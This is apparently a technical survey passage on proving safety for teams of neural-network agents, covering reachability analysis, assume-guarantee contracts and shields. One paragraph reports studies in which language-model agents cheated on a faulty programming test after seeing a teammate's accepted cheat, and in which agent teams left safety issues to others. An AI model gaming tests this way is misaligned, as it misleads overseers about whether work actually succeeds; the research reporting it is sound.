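Sometimes agents depend on each other. Brorholt and colleagues model a line of cars, each of which must stay more than 0 and less than 200 meters behind the car in front. A car in the middle can brake to avoid the car ahead, but it cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. After a collision both cars stop, and a stopped car can no longer keep its distance from the car ahead. So no proof exists for a middle car alone, but one does if we assume that the car behind keeps its distance. The proof for the rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the proofs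 can start there and move forward.

If the same cars drove around a ring road, there would be no rearmost car and the assumptions would form a circle. Brorholt and colleagues exclude circular assumptions because such reasoning is "generally unsound", and Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) also warn of the danger. But circular reasoning is sound in some cases. On the ring road, when the first car to hit another violated its guarantee, every other car would have met its own up to that moment, so a proof rule that reasons one time step at a time can be sound. Adalat and colleagues also allow circular guarantees, by checking all the agents' contracts at once.

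### What the 2026 survey counts as a violation

The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation by a cooperative team as follows:

violation ⟺ for some agent i and some feasible memory state hᵢ, fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) is in Y

Here fᵢ is the agent's policy network, oᵢ is its current observation, and Y is the set of forbidden outputs. Engineers can then check the agents independently and in parallel, and the team is as safe as its least safe agent. Marzari and colleagues also stress that safety in teams arises from interaction, and they leave open when separate checks are enough. By the rectangle condition, they are enough if every combination of outputs outside Y is safe.

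At the doorway, no choice of forbidden outputs correctly classifies all four joint actions, even if the engineers choose a different set for each robot.

| Joint action | What happens | Nothing forbidden | Neither robot may enter | Only robot 2 may not enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | Safe | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Only robot 1 enters | Safe | No violation | False alarm | No violation |
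| Only robot 2 enters | Safe | No violation | False alarm | False alarm |
| Both enter | Collision | Missed | Violation | Violation |

The definition works well for requirements that a single agent can both meet and violate on its own. Other requirements depend on what several agents do at once, or on what they fail to do over a whole run.

| Requirement | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No robot drives faster than 2 meters per second | Yes | Each robot controls its own speed |
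| No robot drives into a parked robot that it can see | Yes | The parked robot does not move |
| Five agents together take at most ten apples a day | Only with quotas | A limit of two each is safe, but one agent may not take four while another takes none |
| Two drones never enter the same cell | No | Each move may be safe alone but not together |
| Two drones stay within eight cells of each other | No | If they are seven cells apart, either can back away by one cell, but not both |
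| Every parcel reaches the door | No | No single action breaks the requirement |

Farooq and Iqbal require their search drones to avoid collisions, keep a minimum separation, avoid deadlock, maintain an unbroken communication network, and stay inside the search area. Only the last of these five safety requirements fits the survey's definition.

Brorholt and colleagues point out that any team requirement can formally be split into individual ones by giving every agent the whole requirement. The split is useful only if each agent can judge from its own observations whether it is meeting its part. For example, a robot that cannot see its partner's next move cannot tell whether the two are about to collide.

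Even a requirement that fits the definition may not be fully separate. The definition covers only feasible memory states, and what robot 1 can remember depends on what it has seen robot 2 do.

### How quickly the joint states multiply

Checking the whole team at once avoids these errors, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each of Farooq and Iqbal's drones is in one of the 400 cells of a 20-by-20 grid and has one of nine velocities, so a single drone has 3,600 possible states.

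| Drones | Combinations of position and velocity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 13 million |
| 3 | 47 billion |
| 5 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 19 years to check every joint state of five drones. Checking each drone separately is appealing because it covers only 18,000 states in total.

These figures leave out messages, found targets and other variables that the drones' policies use. With those included, Farooq and Iqbal count about 94 million states for one drone and 8.8 × 10¹⁵ for a pair. But using their software, they found that only about 160,000 of the pair's states could occur, largely because of how drones move on the grid. The full count is therefore a poor estimate of the work when a verifier can rule out most states early.

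Brorholt and colleagues encountered this growth when they tried to compute a single shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, for a line of three cars. After 12 hours, the program had done less than 3% of the work. When they reduced the maximum distance between cars from 200 to 50 meters, the single shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds. The separate shields were safe because each car's shield could rely on the car behind.

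Continuous systems have a similar problem. Two cars with four state variables each have eight in total, and the tools in the previous section stopped at six.

### When one partner changes

Suppose robot 1 has the right of way at the doorway, so that R₁ = {0, 1} and R₂ = {0}. Both combinations are safe. The engineers then retrain robot 2 to deliver parcels faster, and it learns to go through when robot 1 is slow. Now R₂ = {0, 1}, and the combinations include the collision. Robot 1's weights have not changed, so everything the engineers proved about its network is still true. But it no longer follows that the team is safe, even though robot 2 may have improved by every measure its engineers checked.

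If the new robot 2 takes only actions that the old proof allowed in each state, the team can do nothing that the proof did not already cover, so the team's safety properties still hold. Its liveness properties may not, because a robot 2 that always waits also meets this condition.

Retraining one agent can also invalidate checks on other agents. Farooq and Iqbal check their five drones in ten pairs, and use 1,000 runs of the trained team to estimate how the surrounding drones behave. If one drone is retrained, the four pairs that include it need a new check. So do the other six, because their drones react to the retrained one and the 1,000 runs were recorded before the retraining.

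Software agents built on language models provide related evidence, although nobody trained them together as teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave such agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents with the same weights did. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that detects sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. With the older Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos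 Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested. So a single agent's good result did not predict how a team would do, and neither did a small gap on a different task. The causes may not carry over to robots that learned together. Vaid's agents copied code that they could read, and members of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams often left safety problems outside their own assignments to others. The effect also varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. The studies do support the narrower point that any network's behavior can change greatly while its weights stay the same, because its partners change what it observes.

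## Proofs about several neural networks acting together, 2018 to 2026

A proof about a whole team has to follow all its policies and their surroundings together, because each action changes what every agent observes next. Researchers started with single agents. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) describe a 2018 method for one network in a fully predictable environment, a later version for networks with memory, and their own method for an environment that can respond in several ways to the same action. They checked properties with a time limit, such as "the agent stays out of the water for the next five steps", because bugs often appear within a few steps and a limit makes it possible to determine exactly whether a property holds.

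Their tool translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Take a ReLU with input z, which is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output x. With an extra variable δ that is either 0 or 1, four constraints describe it exactly:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u · δ, x ≤ z − l · (1 − δ)

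If δ = 1, the constraints force x = z, and if δ = 0, they force x = 0. To cover several steps, the tool adds a copy of the network for each step and connects the copies through the equations of the environment. A solver then searches for values that satisfy every constraint and violate the property. If no such values exist, the property holds. This method does not require the networks to belong to the same agent.

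### Two aircraft that both maneuver

Julian and Kochenderfer assumed in their proof for VerticalCAS that the intruder flies level. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, dropped this assumption and gave each aircraft its own copy of the system. Every second, each pilot receives an advisory and picks an acceleration that the advisory permits. The researchers asked whether pilot 1 can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, whatever pilot 2 does.

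Each pilot had at most two possible responses to choose from each second, so there were up to four combinations per second and 4⁵ = 1,024 over five seconds. In every test, the aircraft started less than 100 feet apart vertically, 25 seconds before they would also lose horizontal separation. The table gives the time taken by the fastest of three versions of the tool.

| Intruder's starting height relative to aircraft 1 | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead | 4 seconds ahead | 5 seconds ahead |
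|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 feet below | 0.5 s | 59 s | No answer in an hour | No answer in an hour |
| 10 feet above | 3.2 s | 994 s | No answer in an hour | No answer in an hour |
| 50 feet above | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 3.2 s | 9.6 s |
| 90 feet above | 0.2 s | 0.9 s | 3.4 s | 9.2 s |

Even the best results cover only a fifth of the encounter, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covered all of it. A "yes" also means only that pilot 1 has a good response available, not that pilot 1 will choose it. For a trained team, engineers usually want to know what the policies will do.

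In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) presented a method for verifying teams of any size whose agents combine neural networks with hand-written rules. The method uses an abstraction to reduce a question about arbitrarily many agents to one about a bounded number. They tested it on a social dilemma game about guarding.

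### A line of cars

Forward reachability avoids listing every combination of choices. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, applied it to a line of cars that each try to keep a fixed distance from the car in front. Car i has three state variables: its speed, its acceleration, and the difference between its actual and desired gap. They change according to

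xᵢ(t+1) = A · xᵢ(t) + N · xᵢ₋₁(t) + B · uᵢ(t)

Here N describes the effect of the car in front, and uᵢ is the command that car i's network computes from both cars' states. The calculation needs only a box of possible states for car i and another for the car in front, so it can handle the cars one at a time.

| Cars | One car at a time | All cars as one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 s | 4.0 s |
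| 2 | 7.0 s | 75 s |
| 3 | 11.6 s | 563 s |
| 4 | 14.2 s | 3,637 s |
| 5 | 20.8 s | 41,025 s (over 11 hours) |

Gates and colleagues report that both methods gave the same bounds, and they used the faster one for nine cars. When the calculation is split, each car's box comes from the states that its neighbor can actually reach, so the method avoids the mistake of the two robots at the doorway, which was to assume that the neighbor will behave well.

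Boxes work for this problem partly because each car's own variables include the gap to the car in front, so one box is enough to check for a collision. Two robots moving around a warehouse floor are harder to verify, because separate boxes for their positions lose relationships such as "robot 2 moves left whenever robot 1 moves right".

In the nine-car test, the proof also covered only half a second, divided into five equal steps, and the cars' starting speeds differed by at most half a percent. The networks had two layers of 15 neurons and had learned to imitate a conventional controller that plans a few steps ahead.

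### Games against a well-informed opponent

In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) studied what an agent can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. They modeled two cars that compete for parking spaces. A neural network assigns each position to one of 16 cells, and the cars choose actions based on these cells. The method divides the continuous parking area into regions within which the network gives the same output, then computes a nearly optimal strategy by repeatedly updating the value of each region.

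In that model, both agents know the full state. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, restricted one of them. A car approaches a crossing and sees the pedestrian only through a network, which takes two successive positions and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The pedestrian knows everything, including the network's latest answer, and can step out just when the network rates crossing as unlikely. The value of the game is the best result that the car can guarantee on average:

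V = max over the car's strategies of min over the pedestrian's strategies of E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …]

β is a discount factor, and a collision brings a negative reward. A high value is therefore compatible with a small chance of a collision, unlike a proof that collisions never happen.

These methods also construct a strategy instead of checking one an agent has already learned. An engineer could use them to find how much safety is possible with a given perception network, but not whether a trained driving policy achieves it.

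### Why forward sets fail when agents avoid each other

Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, applied forward reachability analysis to an agent that steers around a stationary one. The agents never collided in simulation, but the analysis could not prove that they never would.

The false alarm occurs because the tool uses convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Suppose the parked robot is at 0, and another robot collides with it if the two are within 1 meter of each other sideways. The moving robot passes between 1.5 and 3 meters away, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so its true sideways positions are −3 to −1.5 and 1.5 to 3. A convex set that contains both ranges must include everything from −3 to 3, including the parked robot's position. Policies that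 avoid collisions well are especially likely to cause this false alarm, because they go around obstacles.

Backward reachability starts from the collision instead. The states that lead to a collision on the next step all lie near it, whichever side the robot comes from, so a convex set can enclose them without including many other states. However, earlier backward methods for neural networks required a stationary obstacle. Two moving robots can collide anywhere on the floor, so a set of dangerous floor positions would cover all of it.

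Dong and colleagues' method, ReBAR, therefore works with the position of robot 2 relative to robot 1:

p = (x₂ − x₁, y₂ − y₁)

For two robots, each of radius 0.5, the collision set C is the square in which both coordinates of p are between −1 and 1. This square is the same wherever the robots meet.

### From one step to all later steps

The relative backprojection set contains every p from which the two policies can bring the robots into C on the next step. Its exact shape may be complicated, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. The engineer chooses a direction a for each side, or facet, of the polygon, and a solver finds out how far the dangerous positions extend that way:

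minimize a · pₜ, subject to Xₜ being in the permitted state space and pₜ₊₁ being in C

X is the joint state of all agents, and the two policies and the equations of motion determine pₜ₊₁ from Xₜ. For a facet with direction a, if the minimum of a · p over the dangerous positions is b, every dangerous position satisfies a · p ≥ b. The polygon consists of the points that satisfy this inequality for every facet. Because the networks use ReLUs, each minimization is a mixed-integer linear program, and each facet is as close to the dangerous positions as its direction allows.

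In a corridor, p is a single number and there are only two directions, a = 1 and a = −1. Suppose the robots' policies push them apart so that pₜ₊₁ = 1.5pₜ. The next position is in C if 1.5pₜ is between −1 and 1, so the minimum in both problems is −0.67, and the dangerous positions run from −0.67 to 0.67, where the robots are already colliding. If the policies instead pull the robots together so that pₜ₊₁ = 0.8pₜ, the dangerous positions run from −1.25 to 1.25, and two robots 1.2 apart will collide on the next step.

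The guarantee follows by induction if the polygon lies entirely inside C. If the robots are not colliding now, their p is outside C and therefore outside the polygon, so they will not be colliding on the next step either. The same argument applies to every later step, so a calculation about a single step proves safety with no time limit.

This condition is hard to meet because a heavy vehicle may need several steps to brake, and the calculation considers every speed in the permitted state space. Two such vehicles can be just outside C but approaching each other too fast to stop, so the polygon extends beyond C no matter how good the policies are.

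When the polygon extends beyond C, engineers can use it while the robots are running. Before each step, a small linear program checks whether the robots' measured positions, with their margins of error, could lie in the polygon. If they could not, the next step is safe. The program contains no neural networks and takes about 1.4 milliseconds. It can raise an alarm but does not choose a safe action.

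### What ReBAR proved

For their main test, Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a hand-written rule for avoiding collisions, and the networks copied it closely. Each robot's position measurement could be off by up to 0.5 in each direction, which equals the robot's radius. Computing the polygon took 11 seconds.

The polygon extended beyond C, mainly where robot 2 was to the lower right of robot 1. The robots' goals were in the opposite arrangement, so their paths tended to cross. Dong and colleagues therefore did not prove the pair safe everywhere. Two million random simulations had found a smaller dangerous region inside the polygon. They say ReBAR found dangerous cases that the simulations missed, but some of the extra area may be safe, since the polygon is an over-approximation. They report a proof of safety for all time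 only for the scene with a parked agent.

They also timed the method on teams of up to ten agents, whose networks had two layers of 20 neurons. ReBAR checks every pair of agents separately, and the last column assumes that one computer works through the pairs in turn.

| Agents | Pairs | Average time per pair | All pairs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 s | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 202 s | 34 minutes |
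| 8 | 28 | 251 s | 2 hours |
| 10 | 45 | 322 s | 4 hours |

Checking ten agents would take only minutes if each pair had its own computer. But the researchers had not trained these agents to avoid one another, so the online check marked unsafe regions for them. The result shows how computing time grows with the number of agents, but not that a ten-agent team can pass the check.

All the tested agents had linear equations of motion, and each agent's policy received the noisy positions of every agent. The policies were therefore decentralized only in that each agent had its own network. Dong and colleagues leave the case where agents have only local observations to future work.

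### Why these pairwise proofs add up

Pairwise checks work better for collisions than for the lift that holds only two robots, because a collision always involves two robots. Other robots still matter, since robot 1 may swerve into robot 2 to avoid robot 3.

ReBAR accounts for this in its optimization problem. Xₜ contains the states of all ten agents, but the problem includes the policies of only the two being checked. The other eight may be anywhere in the permitted state space. If the polygon for robots 1 and 2 lies inside C, the two cannot start to collide, wherever robot 3 is. If this holds for all 45 pairs, the team is safe.

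The same feature limits how many checks engineers must repeat after a change. If they retrain one agent in a team of ten that has passed, they have to repeat the nine checks that include that agent. The other 36 remain valid because they never relied on its policy. Farooq and Iqbal's pairwise checks don't have this advantage.

However, this approach produces more false alarms, because the solver may place the other eight agents in arrangements that the team never reaches, even on top of one another, and find a collision that could not happen in practice. The induction also assumes that the team stays within the permitted state space. If robot 3 could drive outside the floor area that the calculation covered, a separate proof is needed to show that it won't.

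### Agents with memory

In the framework of Hosseini and colleagues, each agent can act on its own observations and a memory h. At every step, the network computes an action and an updated memory:

rᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ) = (aᵢ, hᵢ′)

This setting is close to that of the decentralized teams in the warehouse example, except that the environment has a set of possible responses to each joint action, with no probabilities attached. A proof has to cover every response in the set.

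For a property with a time limit, the verifier encodes all the steps as one mixed-integer linear program. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, so a solver always reaches an answer eventually, although the time needed may grow exponentially.

Properties without a time limit are undecidable in general, even for a single agent. A network with memory can simulate any computer program if it can store numbers with unlimited precision, and it can be built so that an output eventually rises above a threshold if and only if the program stops. A verifier that could always determine whether the output ever rises above the threshold could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but there are usually far too many memory states to check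 one by one.

In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues published a similar theorem for agents without memory. Hosseini and colleagues point out an error in its proof, which uses ReLUs to build a function with a sudden jump. This is impossible because ReLU networks are continuous.

### Searching for invariants and loops

Hosseini and colleagues' program searches for an inductive invariant in two ways to prove that a property always holds. For example, the property could be that the robot described earlier, which steers halfway back to its line at every step, always stays within 12 cm of the line.

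- Starting small, the program takes the initial states, −10 to 10 cm, and computes the next ones, −5 to 5 cm. These lie inside the set it already has, so the robot can never leave that set.
- Starting large, it takes every position in the aisle, say −80 to 80 cm. After three steps, the robot is within 10 cm wherever it began. The program then only has to check the first few steps from the actual starting positions.

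A loop can disprove a claim that something eventually happens. For example, two robots might meet in a doorway, back away and try again. If they return to exactly the same positions and memories without having gone through, they can repeat this forever. The memories have to match too, because a robot that counts its attempts might behave differently on the tenth.

The search procedure printed in the paper tests a weaker condition than the paper's definition of a loop. It collects the states the system can be in at each step without having reached the goal, and it reports a loop if the sets for two different steps overlap. Suppose a robot starts in cell 0 or cell 1 and moves forward one cell per step until it reaches cell 5. After one step it is in cell 1 or cell 2. Cell 1 is in both sets, so the procedure reports a loop, even though the robot never visits a cell twice and always reaches the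 goal. A correct search has to check that a single run returns to the same state, as the definition requires.

Hosseini and colleagues tested properties with no time limit only on single agents. They proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. The proofs took 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the permitted angle. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the method gave no answer within 10,000 seconds for two of the four angles. These proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

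The team tests used *Simple Spread*, a game in which two or four agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Unlike Gates and colleagues' cars and Dong and colleagues' robots, these agents learned by reinforcement learning. Each network had two recurrent layers of 8 units. The program checked two properties of the first agent, with time limits t of up to nine steps:

- it reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays at one for t more
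- from each of the first t steps, it is at a landmark again within t steps

The running time grew almost exponentially with t. The paper reports that the property about staying held and the other failed, but this is impossible, because an agent that arrives by step 9 and stays for nine steps is at a landmark at some point in every nine-step period that begins by step 9. The paper may have swapped the two labels, so its running times are more reliable evidence than its verdicts.

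The test was also easier than others the framework allows. Every agent observed the positions of all the agents and landmarks, so none had to act on a partial view. Neither property covered collisions, although avoiding them is part of the game.

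## Contracts and shields for learning teams, 2018 to 2026

The verifiers described so far examine trained networks, so every retrained agent needs a new check. Engineers can instead start by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each agent, which specifies the behavior it must guarantee and its assumptions about the other agents. They then prove that these guarantees keep the team safe before letting the agents learn. A shield enforces an agent's guarantee by removing actions that would violate it.

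### The basic rule

Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee proofs for programs that run at the same time and can interfere with each other. In 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a version for processes that exchange messages, and in 1983, Cliff Jones published one for programs that share memory.

The simplest rule joins two components. Suppose robot 1 follows robot 2 down a warehouse aisle. Let P be "robot 1 never runs into robot 2", and let A be "robot 2 never reverses and never brakes harder than 1 m/s²". The rule is:

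from ⟨A⟩ robot 1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ robot 2 ⟨A⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ robot 1 ‖ robot 2 ⟨P⟩

The sign ‖ means that the two robots run together, and "true" means that the proof assumes nothing. The conclusion follows in three steps:

1. Robot 2 keeps A in any surroundings, including an aisle with robot 1 behind it.
2. A therefore holds in every run of the pair.
3. Robot 1 guarantees P in every run in which A holds, so P holds in every run of the pair.

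Robot 2's guarantee does not depend on robot 1, so the argument is not circular. To check robot 1, a verifier needs only the short statement A, not robot 2's network. If engineers retrain robot 2, they only have to recheck that it satisfies A.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, applied this reasoning to a car with an automatic braking system. One contract covers the brakes and the vehicle, and requires the car to stop within three seconds if the camera network classifies a light as red. The other requires the network to recognize red lights. No one can prove this for every possible image, so they proposed grouping known inputs into regions and using a verifier to check that the network gives the same answer throughout each region. The contract gives no guarantee outside those regions. They had already tried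 this method on an ACAS Xu network, and proved 125 regions free of any wrong advisory and another 52 free of particular wrong advisories.

The components in that example belong to one vehicle, and the network has finished learning. In a team that is still learning, the policies of each agent's partners keep changing, so some mechanism has to enforce the partners' guarantees.

### Shields, and the cost of splitting them

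Koenighofer et al. (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a shield can either restrict the agent to safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action after it chooses. Both methods work during training and in use, and the safety guarantee holds whatever policy the agent follows. This suits agents that develop unexpected strategies, because they can still find tactics that nobody foresaw, but only tactics made up of permitted actions.

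A central shield for a team permits or forbids joint actions. To compute one, a program treats all the agents as a single player in a game against the environment and finds the joint actions after which the team can always stay safe. At run time, the agents have to agree on a joint action before any of them moves, which requires instant communication.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a central shield into local ones that need no communication. Their program starts with one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time. At the doorway that only one robot can enter, it might go as follows:

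1. It starts with "both wait", so each robot may only wait.
2. It tries to let robot 1 enter. The only new combination is "robot 1 enters, robot 2 waits", which is safe, so the program keeps the action.
3. It tries to let robot 2 enter as well. The new combinations include "both enter", so the program rejects the action.

Robot 1 now has the right of way only because the program considered it first. The team can no longer let robot 2 through while robot 1 waits, although that would also be safe. The loss can be greater. If two agents must always both choose 0 or both choose 1, the central shield permits (0, 0) and (1, 1), but local shields can permit only one of these.

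Some shields also store information about past events, and each local shield must be able to update this information without access to the other agents' actions. The program rejects any action that would prevent this. Melcer and colleagues proved that the resulting local shields enforce everything the central shield enforces, and that the agents always have at least one safe joint action. In their experiments, agents with local shields performed about as well as agents with a central one. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in a grid world, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

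However, the program needs a central shield to start from. In the experiments of *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), computing a central shield failed on grid maps with more than two agents.

### When agents see different things

The 2022 method also requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information, which robots with their own cameras rarely do. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis removed this requirement in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). In their example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can observe which state they are in. The team is safe if the program makes agent 2 always choose 0, because agent 1 can then match or differ as the state requires. If the program instead fixes agent 1's action at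 0, agent 2 lacks the information to choose correctly.

The program therefore has to make compatible choices for all states at once. It writes them as one large logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make it true. No algorithm can solve every case of the general problem, so the program sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, added memory to local shields, so that each shield tracks every situation the team might be in, given what its own robot has seen. This can help even robots that see nothing. If they start from known positions, their shields can follow a fixed timetable that takes each robot to its target without a collision.

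The researchers tested the shields on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, using robots that chose at random among the permitted actions. The table shows the results for their most permissive shield.

| Robots | How far each robot sees | Collisions | Shield has no safe action to offer | All robots reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
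| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | Nothing | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | No shield | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The shields prevented every collision, but when three robots could see only one cell, the shield ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. A real robot would still have to do something then. A stricter shield never ran out, but it mostly kept the robots in place, and two robots that could see two cells reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs. Yang and Yoshida counted a collision only when two robots ended up in the same cell, so head-on swaps between cells would not have counted.

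### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield altogether. They compute each agent's shield separately and let it rely on the promises of agents earlier in a fixed order. In their line of cars, numbered from the back, the proof for car i has the form

⟨G₁ and G₂ and … and Gᵢ₋₁⟩ car i ⟨Gᵢ⟩

Here Gᵢ is car i's promise to stay within the permitted distances of the car in front.

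The program computes the shields before the agents learn anything, so the proof cannot depend on their policies. It relies on the fact that a shield only removes possible runs. The program computes car 3's shield assuming that cars 1 and 2 may do anything their guarantees allow. The shields and policies those cars later receive can only restrict this behavior, so car 3's shield still works.

All the controlled cars face the same problem, so the program needed to compute only one shield, which took 6.5 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues then used copies of it in nine cars following a car they did not control.

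The promises also made learning easier. Because the shields prevent each car from hitting the one in front, a car's experience depends on the car ahead of it but not on the car behind. The researchers could therefore train the cars one at a time from front to back, each behind cars that had already finished learning, which eliminated the moving target problem.

The score was the sum of the cars' following distances over 100 seconds, where lower is better. Shielded cars that chose at random scored 71,871, and the best cars trained one at a time scored 26,435. MAPPO, a common team training method, reached 16,854 in its best run without shields, but those cars drove very close together and risked a crash. Most of its other runs did much worse, largely because of penalties for unsafe distances. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shields, because the two groups also used different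 learning algorithms.

A second test shows that the order need not be a line. Ten chemical production units supply one another and two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two units cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. The researchers therefore added a guarantee for every unit that it would not run empty, with each unit relying on the guarantees of the units upstream. Computing the shields took less than a second. Training one unit at a time gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy that controlled all the units and 291 for MAPPO.

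These teams are proved safe in the model. Their scores come from measurements, and this training does not guarantee the best possible team, because each agent minimizes only its own cost function.

### Certifying a circle of promises

Some teams have no natural order, like the cars on a ring road. Adalat and colleagues let every agent rely on the promises of all the others:

⟨all promises except Gᵢ⟩ agent i ⟨Gᵢ⟩, for every agent i

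Circular statements like these prove nothing by themselves, so the researchers' program checks the whole contract at once. It turns each promise into a small monitor that records whether the agent has broken it, and combines the monitors with a model of the environment. It then uses the rectangle condition to search for an inductive invariant, a set of states in which every agent has kept its promise and which the system cannot leave. The program certifies the contract if the starting state lies in this set and the promises together imply the team's safety requirement.

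Checking all the promises together removes the need for an order, but it means dealing with the joint states of the whole team again. The largest tests had three agents. Adalat and colleagues' version of the car platoon had three cars and a maximum distance of 20, while Brorholt and colleagues' had ten cars and a maximum distance of 200 meters.

The game *Pressure Plate* shows what a contract adds. Two holders stand on plates that keep doors open, and a runner has to reach a goal behind the doors, always having a way back until it gets there. A shield for the runner alone has to keep it out of every doorway, because a holder might step off a plate. If the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it through. This contract does not really need circular reasoning, since the holders can keep their promises whatever the runner does.

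Many contracts may be safe, and some leave room for better teamwork than others. The researchers' program therefore tries out a large number of contracts before training and keeps those it can certify. During training, a selection rule switches between the certified contracts. After trying each one, it picks the contract with the highest value of

μ + β · √(log(1 + N) / n)

Here μ is the team's recent average reward under that contract, n is how often the rule has recently used the contract, and N is the total of n across all contracts, with a minimum of 1. The second term, weighted by the constant β, favors rarely used contracts. The team changes contracts only between games, and Adalat and colleagues proved that it stays safe throughout. They also proved that the best safe policy remains available if at least one certified contract permits it, but not that learning will find it.

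| Benchmark | Safety requirement | Contracts tried | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Every car keeps a permitted distance | 12,001 | 22 |
| Grid routing | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Trains | No train ends up in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Foraging | No agent tries to load food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 |
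| Warehouse | Empty robots do not block robots carrying requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |

In grid routing, Pressure Plate and the warehouse, the requirement could not be split into ordinary local shields, so contracts made shielded learning possible without a central controller. In the other three benchmarks, teams with contracts received more reward than teams with ordinary local shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team. Each result comes from only three training runs.

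There is less evidence for choosing among contracts. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, so there was no choice to learn, and no benchmark had more than two certified contracts that were stricter than the safety requirement itself. Most of the safety requirements also concern orderly teamwork rather than physical harm, and only the car platoon's is about crashes.

### Contracts that allow some failures

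The contracts of Brorholt and of Adalat and their colleagues forbid every violation. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, instead allow failures at a stated rate. Their contracts concern getting a job done, such as pressing a button that opens a gate. Each one names a subtask, a time limit, a required probability of success and a rule for which subtask comes next. An agent's success probability on subtask x is

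p(x) = lowest probability, over all permitted starting states, of completing x within the time limit

If a job consists of k subtasks in a row, the team completes it with probability at least

p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₖ)

Ten subtasks with a 99% success rate each would therefore guarantee about 90% for the whole job.

The contract does not specify which agent does the work. A rook can replace a knight without changes to the other agents' policies if it reaches the same success rate in the same time. The researchers tested this in a maze where a rook, a king and a knight have to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Their program repeatedly assigned subtasks to the pieces, trained them, measured their success and reassigned the subtasks they did badly. After 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at one of its subtasks only 1% of the time, so the program switched to another route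 through the maze. It later gave the knight two subtasks that another piece had failed.

By the end, the six subtasks on the chosen route had estimated success rates between 98% and 100%, which multiply to about 96%. The team completed the maze in the one run the researchers recorded. They replaced pieces only during training, so the experiment does not show how well a new piece would work in a finished team.

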